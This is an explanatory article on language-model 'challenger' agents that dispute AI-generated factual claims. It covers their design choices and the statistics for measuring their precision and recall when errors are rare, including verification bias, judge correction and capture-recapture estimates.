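# Adversarial challenger agents for checking AI-generated factual claims: why genuine errors are hard to detect

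## What a challenger agent is asked to do

A challenger agent is a program, built on a large language model, that reads factual claims from another model and disputes those that are wrong or lack support. Language models write fluent answers in which most statements tend to be right, but the wording doesn't show which ones are wrong. Few readers have time to check every statement, so developers have tried giving the job to a second model, variously called a verifier, critic, skeptic or auditor, in medicine, law and news. Systems differ a good deal in what the second model sees and what it may do, but the steps around it are much the same, and a single small mistake can illustrate them.

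### One wrong number, stage by stage

An AI system answering cardiology questions gave 175 beats per minute as the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode, a period of very fast beating in the heart's upper chambers, but the guideline gives 170. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found this error in two separate answers while testing a checking pipeline against four European Society of Cardiology guidelines.

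In the first step of the pipeline, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote six or seven sentences on each of 160 questions. It wrote from memory, without guideline text, because the researchers wanted errors to arise on their own. They told it to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge, since a checker can miss an error in a vague sentence.

A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into single-fact claims, so that the threshold could be checked separately. It also set aside statements about the individual patient, which cannot be checked against a general guideline.

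For each remaining claim, a search program fetched the five closest passages from a collection of 627 records built from the guidelines. This search limits which errors the checker can catch. If the passage with 170 is not among the five, the checker sees nothing that contradicts 175.

The challenger, GPT-4.1-mini, then read the claim beside its five passages and returned one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or unverifiable (called "not found" or "not enough information" in other systems). It also had to name the passage it relied on and give a one-sentence reason. A "refuted" verdict counted as a challenge and flagged the claim. Claims that received either of the other two verdicts were accepted.

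In many systems, an adjudicator, either a person or another model, decides whether the challenge is right. The cardiology pipeline ran without one. It sent every refuted claim straight back to GPT-5.4 for rewriting, along with the checker's reason, then split and checked the new answer again, for up to three rounds. Afterwards, the researchers adjudicated by hand all 606 claims flagged in the first pass. Without an adjudicator, the rewriter acts on mistaken challenges and may turn a correct claim into an error, which is known as correction harm.

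The checker accepted the 175, so it never got that far. A practising internist caught the error later, while reviewing 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Such an error can get through because the search fails to find the right passage or because the checker misses the five-beat difference. Masimov and colleagues estimate that comparing the numbers and recommendation verbs in each claim and passage would have caught four of the five errors the internist found, which suggests that the search had usually found the right passage. Since either stage can fail, there is reason to test them separately. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does this with a framework that compares models across the whole fact-checking process, not just on the verdict.

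### "Wrong" and "unsupported" are different charges

A claim is wrong when the facts contradict it. It is unsupported when the available evidence does not establish it, though it may still be true. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses this distinction in a dataset of 185,445 claims. People, not a model, wrote the claims by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

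Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence is Wikipedia's description of her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. A sentence saying that Canada had refused her citizenship would refute the claim. Yet they accept that "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. That refutation depends on the fact that an island cannot belong to two archipelagos. This fact is in neither the claim nor the evidence, so anyone choosing between "refuted" and "not enough information" needs some knowledge of the world, even under a rule that discourages using it.

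In the cardiology study, 50 of the 606 flagged claims were correct according to some other medical source, and nothing in the guideline collection directly contradicted them. A challenger can fairly say that the collection doesn't support such a claim, but not that the claim is wrong.

Another 37 followed a different edition of a guideline from the one in the collection. Suppose an older edition set a cut-off at 50 and the current one sets it at 55. An answer of 50 accurately reproduces the older edition, but a doctor who acts on it today uses the wrong number. The verdict depends on the edition as much as on the claim. *TRUE* (2022), a re-evaluation of methods for checking factual consistency, includes a dataset built on this dependence. The dataset pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual revision. For each pair, annotators wrote one fact that the old sentence supports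 and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds.

The number of errors a challenger finds depends partly on a rule, set beforehand, for what counts as an error, and published rules conflict. When *TRUE* reuses the FEVER data, it counts supported claims as consistent and all others, including those labelled "not enough information", as inconsistent. When Masimov's group compared two checkers, they put "refuted" claims in one category and both "supported" and "unverifiable" claims in the other. A claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes is therefore an error under the first rule but acceptable under the second.

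Each rule suits a different kind of task. A summary should contain nothing that its source lacks, so a claim missing from the source is an error. An answer drawn from general medical knowledge will contain true claims that 627 records leave out, so a missing claim mostly reflects the limits of the records. The workable definition of a genuine error is a claim that is wrong, or one that lacks support in a task that requires it. If a study doesn't specify which of these it counts, its precision and recall are hard to interpret.

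### The four outcomes and what people compute from them

A challenger either disputes or accepts each claim, and each claim is either a genuine error or acceptable, so there are four possible outcomes. Disputing a genuine error is a hit, and disputing an acceptable claim is a false alarm. Accepting a genuine error is a miss. Accepting an acceptable claim is a correct acceptance, which is by far the most common outcome in practice. The invented counts below are for a challenger that has read 1,000 claims.

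| | Challenged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine errors | 30 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 40 |
| Acceptable claims | 48 (false alarms) | 912 (correct acceptances) | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all claims that are genuine errors, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of genuine errors that the challenger disputed, 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable claims that it disputed, 48 of 960, or 5%. Precision is the share of challenges that dispute a genuine error, 30 of 78, or about 38%. Precision looks poor beside recall and the false-alarm rate because prevalence is low, which lowers precision even when the other two rates stay the same.

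"Miss rate" can mean either the share of errors that the challenger missed (10 of 40, or 25%) or the share of accepted claims that are errors (10 of 922, or about 1%). Masimov and colleagues use the second meaning when they estimate how many bad claims their checker let through. A challenger with a 1% miss rate in this second sense can still overlook a quarter of all errors, or most of them.

Researchers also report single-number summaries. Accuracy, the share of all claims handled correctly, is 94% here, but a challenger that never objected would score 96%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging recall with the share of acceptable claims that the challenger accepted, which gives 85%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.51. These scores for the same agent on the same claims range from 0.51 to 0.94, and a reader needs the four counts to convert one into another.

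### Choices in setting up the job

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording of a challenger's instruction for factual questions. A first agent, the Proponent, argues for one answer. A second agent, the Challenger, is told, "Question the Proponent's evidence and argue for the most strongly supported alternative answer." It must also "cite specific passages that the Proponent overlooked or misinterpreted", and it may not reuse the Proponent's evidence or bring in information from outside the task. It replies under the headings challenge, counter-evidence, reasoning and conclusion. A third agent, the Synthesizer, reads the exchange and picks the best-supported answer.

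Keramati and colleagues report experiments only on essay scoring, so they give no results for this wording on factual questions. The wording is still useful to examine because almost every clause reflects a choice that other designers have made differently.

An agent told to argue for an alternative must assume that one exists, and it has no way to reply that the Proponent is right. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, instructed their Challenger to "Look for counterevidence, missing qualifiers and context errors", but also to "Never manufacture an opposing position". It could report supporting evidence if it found any, and was told to return an empty list where evidence was missing. They tested the system on claims from professional fact-checks, not on text from a model. The cardiology checker had an even more neutral task,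 choosing among three verdicts.

An agent told to refute a claim will probably find more errors but also raise more false alarms. Keramati's group seem to have worried about this in mathematics, where they made the second agent "cooperative but skeptical" because they considered a wrong verification a failure in itself. The same reasoning applies equally to factual claims.

A designer can also narrow the challenger's instruction to attack, rather than soften it. In *LegalHalluLens* (2026), a system for checking what models extract from legal documents, an agent named the Skeptic asks set questions for each type of claim. For a number, it asks whether the value appears verbatim in the source or whether a common value has replaced it, which is the question that needed asking about the 175. For an obligation, it asks whether the extraction keeps the source's modal verb.

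Designers also have to decide how much of the original answer to show the challenger. A claim checker must see the claim, but its designer can hide the surrounding answer, the first model's reasoning and the sources it cited. Keramati's Challenger reads the Proponent's whole argument. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, the Challenger works from the claim and the passages and never sees the reply of the Advocate, the agent that looks for the strongest case. Designers hide material because models tend to agree with answers they are shown. A training method called MARCH also relies on blind checking.

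*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes concealment furthest, though it deals with computer tasks rather than factual prose. One agent writes the requirements for a correct solution before seeing any candidate, so that the requirements cannot be shaped to fit it. Another agent challenges those requirements by looking for an outcome that would pass every check but be wrong, or one that would be right but fail.

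A challenger that sees a claim without its original paragraph may dispute it for an ambiguity that the paragraph would have resolved. Thorne and colleagues give the example "David Beckham was with United" and point out that Wikipedia has entries for many things called United, including airlines.

A challenger agent may or may not be allowed to search for more evidence. Keramati's Challenger is not, and the cardiology checker worked from its five passages. Pavlíček's group excluded search from their main study to separate skill at reading evidence from luck in finding it. In an earlier trial by the same group, with 100 claims and a small model, adding one more search and a second verdict roughly doubled the text processed per claim, from 4,610 tokens (word fragments) to 9,533, but no verdict went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The trial shows that more evidence need not change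 the verdicts of a checker that reads badly. It is too small to show that search is useless, and search should help with true claims that the first passages omit.

Most designers now require the challenger to cite evidence, and the FEVER results support this requirement. Thorne and colleagues' first system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right sentences as evidence. Models have improved greatly since 2018, but the gap still shows that a system can often reach the right verdict without finding the right evidence.

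A computer can also check citations. In the Pavlíček system, the Challenger must copy its quotation exactly, and ordinary code confirms that the words appear in the passage. This check catches only invented quotations. In *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts cancer symptoms from clinical notes, flagged claims more often had a real quotation attached to the wrong clinical claim than missing evidence, which accounted for 13 of the 367 claims sent back for revision.

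Finally, either another model or a person settles the dispute. In *LegalHalluLens*, a model called the Arbiter steps in when two rounds of argument end in deadlock. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, shows the physician what a generated report states next to what the patient's data support, and the physician accepts or overrides. *VERGE* requires less human review because it sends people only the claims that the machines cannot resolve, which were 61 of 4,033.

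In the system built by Pavlíček and colleagues, a model called the Auditor reads each quotation without being shown which agent proposed it or which side it is meant to support. Code then derives the verdict from the findings that survive, or abstains if none do. Sun's group are stricter, in that no model in their system can pass a candidate, and a check that crashes or cannot run never counts in a candidate's favour. Both designs guard against an adjudicator being swayed by whichever agent argued last, but they still rely on a model to interpret each piece of evidence.

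### Origins, and another use of the word

Two of the idea's three roots date from 2018. The FEVER dataset made fact-checking a standard task for machines, which had to assign each claim one of three labels and supply evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents to argue against each other before a human judge, as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot assess directly. Their proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that whether this holds in a given setting has to be tested by experiment. Challenger agents take the role of opponent from this scheme, though many face no trained adversary and speak only once.

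The habit of splitting text into claims owes much to *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long answers. It breaks an answer into short statements with one piece of information each and computes

score = (statements that the chosen source supports) ÷ (all statements in the answer).

An answer with 38 supported statements out of 40 scores 95%. In this method, the score is called factual precision, which can be confusing because it measures the writer's accuracy, not the checker's. It equals one minus prevalence, as used in the table above, if every unsupported statement counts as a genuine error. The score doesn't account for omissions, so a model can raise it by saying less.

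*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it: whether the source supports a statement is beyond dispute, all statements matter equally, and the source contains no conflicts. The Shakira example casts doubt on the first assumption. A wrong drug class matters more than a wrong publication date, which casts doubt on the second. The third fails for any collection that holds two editions of a guideline.

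The research literature also uses "challenger" in a different sense. In self-play training, where models improve by working on problems that other models invent, the Challenger sets the problems and the Solver answers them. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a third model scores the Solver's answers between 0 and 1, and the Challenger's reward rises as the average score falls. If the Solver averages 0.3 on a task, the Challenger's reward is 0.7, before a deduction for repetitive tasks. This Challenger is adversarial, but it doesn't dispute claims and isn't rewarded for being right. Results on such agents provide little evidence about whether a model can find a false statement in someone else's answer.

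### Why people want checkers

Demand for checkers comes from mistakes that reach the public. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about the claims its reporters were investigating, just before publishing its findings. The reporters worded each question neutrally and sent it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models they asked mistook an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window for a real photograph. Grok described a fire near Glasgow Central station as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv.

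The charity repeated its questions after publication, and the chatbots often used the new article to correct themselves. Grok, however, withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani and then wrongly asserted that he was not the mayor of New York.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use, and had supplied links to social-media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. These are fair points about what an ordinary user would have seen in the summer of 2026. The figure of 39 is also a count, not a rate. It comes from claims that fact-checkers had already picked out as doubtful, many of them about breaking news, where errors are likely to be far more common than in the everyday answers a challenger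 would have to read.

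## Measuring precision and recall when errors are rare

A challenger's precision falls as errors become rarer, so the same challenger can do well on claims chosen because they looked doubtful and badly on everyday answers. Recall is also hard to measure when errors are rare, because you can't reliably estimate the share a challenger catches from a test that contains only a few.

### How prevalence changes precision

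Take N claims, and write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. There are πN genuine errors, and the challenger disputes a share R of them, which makes πRN hits. There are (1 − π)N acceptable claims, and it disputes a share F of those, which makes (1 − π)FN false alarms. Precision is the hits divided by all the challenges. N cancels, which leaves

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

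The table applies this to a challenger with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Prevalence | Hits per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 3% | 24 | 48.5 | 33% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

When 3% of claims are errors, two in three challenges are mistaken, though 94% of the same challenger's challenges are correct when half the claims are errors.

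Better recall barely helps. A challenger that caught every error would still reach only 38% precision at 3% prevalence, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would bring it to 50%. Solving the formula for F gives the false-alarm rate that a target precision P requires:

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

To reach 80% precision at 3% prevalence, with recall still at 80%, the challenger would have to lower F, the share of acceptable claims it disputes, to about 0.6%. In every 1,000 claims, it could then dispute only six of the 970 acceptable ones, compared with 48 or 49 now.

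The formula is easier to remember in odds. The odds that a challenge is right equal the odds that a randomly chosen claim is wrong, multiplied by R/F. Here R/F is 16, so odds of 3 to 97 become 48 to 97, or roughly 1 to 2.

A designer can't infer a detector's false-alarm rate from how strict its threshold sounds. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a simulation of two detectors for sudden jumps in series of numbers rather than text. Their thresholds looked equally strict, but one had a false-alarm rate of 36.1% and the other 0.27%, because they scaled the data differently. When 2% of the series contained a jump, the first detector's precision was 5.3% and the second's was 88.2%.

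The formula also holds R and F fixed while prevalence changes, but F depends on which acceptable claims the challenger reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect in detectors that search AI agents' records for signs of attack. At a 2% attack rate, one detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks. True claims that look wrong, such as a surprising but accurate number, would presumably lower a challenger's precision in the same way. A false-alarm rate measured mostly on unsurprising facts may therefore not hold for answers that contain many surprising ones.

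### Why AUROC hides this

Many challengers give each claim a suspicion score, and the user sets the score above which a claim is challenged. Researchers often summarise how well these scores separate errors from acceptable claims using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable claim, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

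Because AUROC compares one error with one acceptable claim, it stays the same whether errors make up half the claims or one in a hundred. It also averages over every threshold, including many that would flag more claims than a reviewer could check.

Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study had a precision of only 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the odds formula, its recall was only about four times its false-alarm rate. At the same threshold, its precision would have been about 80% on a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless sessions.

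Subtracting AUROC from 1 gives a more useful number, the average share of acceptable claims that rank above an error. Suppose 1,000 claims contain 30 errors. At an AUROC of 0.879, an average of 117 acceptable claims rank above each error, and even at 0.99, about ten do.

Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. They propose computing precision at several stated prevalences from the measured R and F, which requires no further testing. Readers can do the same for any challenger if both rates are published.

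### How little a few errors can settle

Suppose a test contains nine genuine errors and the challenger catches six. Its measured recall is 67%, but another nine errors could easily have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share p̂ of n items, the Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

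If a challenger catches 6 of 9 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 35% to 88%, so it might miss most errors or only one in eight. If 8 of 10 challenges are right, the interval for precision runs from 49% to 94%, so the result does not convincingly show that most challenges are right.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives that second interval an upper limit of 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out a worse failure: when every item succeeds or every item fails, the interval has zero width, so ten right answers out of ten give an interval of exactly 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) Even with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. They recommend Wilson's interval or a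 Bayesian one.

Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, doesn't solve the problem either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that in simulations with 15 yes-or-no results, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

A sample with more errors gives a more precise estimate of recall, but collecting one takes a lot of labeling. Catching 60 of 90 errors would narrow the interval for recall to between 56% and 76%, but at 3% prevalence someone would have to label about 3,000 claims to find those 90.

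If a test finds no failures in n items, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives this "rule of three" for samples above 30 and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the failures. A challenger that raises no false alarms on 100 acceptable claims may still have a false-alarm rate of 3%. With 80% recall and errors in 3% of claims, its precision could then be as low as 45%.

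### Claims from one answer are not independent

All these intervals assume that claims are independent. Claims from the same answer aren't, because one cause can affect several of them. A model that relies on an old edition of a guideline will get several of the guideline's thresholds wrong, and a search that retrieves the wrong passages may leave the challenger unable to catch any of those errors. The cardiology error of 175 for 170 appeared in two separate answers, so claims in different answers on the same topic can also be dependent.

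Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. Suppose 100 answers yield six claims each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, so the 600 claims carry as much information as 300 independent ones.

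Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to estimate the effect of grouping from the data instead of guessing ρ. His formula starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for each pair of items in the same group. The term is positive when both items scored above average or both below, so the interval widens when items in a group tend to succeed or fail together. On three benchmarks with grouped questions, the corrected standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the naive one. At 3.05 times, nine questions provide about as much information as one independent question.

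The correction needs many groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction gave unreliable intervals on small data sets. A researcher with 20 answers can't make up for having too few groups by splitting the answers into more claims.

### When reviewers check only the challenges

Reviewers tend to check only the claims a challenger has flagged. They can then count the correct flags and the false alarms, which is enough to compute precision. Recall can't be computed without also knowing how many errors the challenger missed, and those errors are among the accepted claims that the reviewers didn't check.

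*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both precision and recall for an AI checker run on published, human-written AI papers. Researchers examined all 316 mistakes the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. This couldn't show how many mistakes the checker had missed, so to measure recall they planted 90 mistakes, of which the checker found 60%. The recall figure therefore describes planted errors, which may not be as hard to find as the natural ones used to measure precision.

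In medicine, this problem has long been known as verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm screening results mainly in patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those biopsies find disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those biopsies find disease.

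Counting only the biopsied patients, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the biopsied patients are only a sample of those scanned. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

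A subtler version occurs when reviewers check both groups, but not equally well. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan look too good at both finding disease and ruling it out. A challenger will also look too good if experts look up every flagged claim but only skim the accepted ones, because they will overlook many of the errors the challenger missed.

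### Sampling the accepted claims

The direct remedy is to read a random sample of the accepted claims. Let H be the number of confirmed hits and A the number of accepted claims. If reviewers read s of the accepted claims and find m errors, then

estimated misses = A × m/s

estimated recall = H / (H + A × m/s)

The hypothetical challenger in the earlier table caught 30 errors and accepted 922 claims. If reviewers read 200 of those accepted claims and find two errors, that suggests 9.2 misses in total and a recall of 77%, close to the true 75%. But two errors in 200 is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, so recall could be between 48% and 92%.

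Finding no errors in a sample of 100 claims would also leave recall uncertain. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 28 misses among the 922 claims and recall as low as 52%.

Cronin and Vickers show how much a single case can change such an estimate. In their screening example, finding one missed cancer in the sample instead of two raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test, with 435 participants, that reported a corrected recall of 100%. Its sample contained no missed cases, and a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

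Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had their result confirmed. The corrected AUROC matched the true value of 0.750 on average, but ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. They calculated that the study was no more precise than one 98% smaller in which everybody had been checked. They conclude that the standard correction is inadequate when there are few missed cases. This is also the situation when a good challenger checks a good writer.

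A better use of the same reading time is to look harder where misses are likely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) makes the general argument. Random sampling is unbiased but noisy when defects are rare, and the ideal would be to sample only the defective items, which nobody can identify beforehand. A second model's objections can serve as a rough guide. Reviewers split the accepted claims into those the second model disputes and those it also accepts, and read a larger share of the disputed group. They then weight each group h back to its full size:

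estimated misses = Σ Nₕ × mₕ/nₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of accepted claims in the group, nₕ the number that reviewers read and mₕ the number of errors they found.

Suppose a second model disputes 40 of the 922 accepted claims. Reviewers read all 40 and find seven errors, then read 160 of the other 882 and find one. The estimated number of missed errors is 7 + 882 × 1/160, or about 12.5. With 30 errors already caught, estimated recall is 30/42.5, or 71%. Pooling the two samples without weights would treat eight errors in 200 claims as a 4% error rate across all 922, giving 37 misses and underestimating recall at 45%.

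If seven of the ten real misses are among the disputed 40, this design cuts the standard error of the estimate from about 6.0 misses to 3.7 while still reading 200 claims. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group that both models accepted, where each error found represents five or six in the group. Reading fewer claims from this group would therefore make the estimate less certain, even though most of them turn out to be correct.

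*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain in a simulated text-classification task. Sampling 60 items from each of ten score bands gave a recall estimate with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

The weighting works only if reviewers choose claims at random within each group. If they pick claims that look suspicious, the errors they find no longer represent those in the rest of the group. With more than one extra model, each combination of verdicts can form its own group, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for up to three screening tests in prostate cancer. Masimov and colleagues used a stratified estimate in their cardiology audit.

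### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Reading hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model to label them, which this literature calls a judge. Judges make mistakes, and when errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real errors a judge catches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that correctly labels 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If 3% of the answers are wrong, this judge will label nearly 12% as wrong.

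If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. Let J be the share of claims the judge marks as errors, R its recall and F its false-alarm rate. Then J = πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for prevalence gives

π = (J − F) / (R − F)

Lee and colleagues write the same formula, which comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on disease screening, in terms of accuracy. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and marks 84 of 1,000 claims as errors. The estimated prevalence is (0.084 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 4%, so there are about 40 errors. If human reviewers have confirmed that 30 of the claims the challenger flagged are errors, its recall is about 75%.

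The result is very sensitive to F, the judge's false-alarm rate. If F is 4%, there are about 51 errors and recall is 59%. If F is 6%, the estimate falls to fewer than 29 errors, which is impossible because people have already confirmed 30. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled acceptable claims.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a rule for how many acceptable claims and how many errors to label. For the judge in the example, the rule gives about eight acceptable claims for every error. The labelled set doesn't need the same proportion of errors as the claims under test, because the formula uses only how the judge performs on each kind of claim. This helps when errors are rare, because researchers can search for errors to label. Several competing corrections become biased if the proportions differ.

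The correction does require the judge's R and F to stay the same, and this assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on exam questions that two models had answered. On biology questions, one judge was far better at marking Qwen 2.5's answers than Gemma 3's, for which R − F was only 0.094. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. But the correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero.

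Measuring the judge separately on each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because dividing by an R − F close to zero magnifies small errors. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's R and F with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when they look poor instead of looking for a formula that gives a more favorable result.

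With challengers, a judge will probably catch a smaller share of the errors left among accepted claims than of errors in general, because those errors have already got past one model. Anyone running a judge only on accepted claims should therefore measure its error rates on those claims. When a known feature such as answer length affects the judge, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the estimate within each length band and then averaging the results.

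Using a judge may not be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge gives a less noisy estimate than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. If 97% of claims are acceptable and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, it must be correct about 97.3% of the time to meet this condition. None of the seven judges they tried met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

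### Estimating errors that nobody found

Two checkers working separately can give an estimate of what both of them missed. The mathematician George Pólya put the idea in terms of proofreaders in 1975, and Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets it out. One proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c errors appear on both lists. If the first catches a share p of all e errors and the second a share q, independently, then a ≈ pe, b ≈ qe and c ≈ pqe. Therefore

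e ≈ ab/c

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, can estimate how many errors the challengers missed. Suppose one challenger finds 30 genuine errors, a second finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20/15, or 40 errors. Together they found 35, so both missed an estimated five, and the first challenger's estimated recall is 30/40, or 75%. The lists must contain only confirmed errors, so people still have to check what each challenger flags. They also need to record which errors appear on both lists, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes for factory inspectors.

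Klazar proves that the estimate is usually close to the true total when a text has many errors. But his guarantee is of little use for short texts. With these catch rates, a text needs about 18,000 errors before the guarantee places the estimate within 20% of the true total 95% of the time. The usual approximation is more favorable, with a standard error of about four errors when the true total is 40.

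The bigger worry is that the two challengers may not detect errors independently. Suppose there are 40 errors, ten of which neither challenger can detect, perhaps because both rely on a document collection that lacks the right passage. Of the other 30, the first finds 24, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 24 × 20/16 = 30, which omits all ten undetectable errors, and no one could tell this from the three counts alone.

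Language models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answer wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy. Two accurate models from the same developer are therefore about the worst pair for this method. A model and a person, or two models with different sources, should do better.

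Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one checker specialises in numbers and the other in quotations, they'll rarely find the same error, and the small overlap inflates the estimated total. For two general-purpose models, though, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

### When a claim is worth a reviewer's time

Low precision isn't always a reason to discard a challenger. Whether a doubtful claim should go to a person depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the claim is an error, M the cost of a miss and C the cost of a false alarm. Sending the claim to review makes sense when

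p × M > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + M)

If a needless check costs £2 of a reviewer's time and a missed error costs £100 to fix later, the threshold for checking a challenge is 2/102, or about 2%. A challenge with a 14% chance of being right, as in the bottom row of the precision table, is then well worth checking. If a missed error costs only £5, the threshold rises to 29% and the same challenge is not worth checking. Claims in the same answer can therefore need different thresholds.

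The rule applies only to human review and assumes that the reviewer is right, although reviewers also disagree. If a model rewrites the claim automatically, C is much larger because the correction itself may do harm.

A challenger's stated confidence may reflect the share of errors in the test set on which its developers tuned it. A challenge that was right 94% of the time when half the claims were errors is right 33% of the time when 3% are, so the developers have to adjust the stated confidence for the prevalence of errors in actual use.

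Most organisations can't review every claim above the threshold. One with time for only 50 claims in 1,000 should first read those with the largest expected saving, which are the 50 with the highest p if costs are equal across claims. Suppose there are 40 errors, and one challenger puts 26 of them in its top 50 while another puts 20. Their recall at that budget is 65% and 50%, compared with 5% for picking claims at random. Comparing challengers at the same budget avoids rewarding one that finds more errors simply by objecting to everything.

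### What a report on a challenger should state

A reader who wants to know how a challenger would perform elsewhere needs rather more than a single score:

- The prevalence of genuine errors in the test, the rule for counting something as an error, and the prevalence expected in use. Precision should appear at both.
- The counts of hits, false alarms, misses and correct acceptances, along with the number of answers the claims came from. If some of these are estimates from a sample, the report should give the sample sizes and weights.
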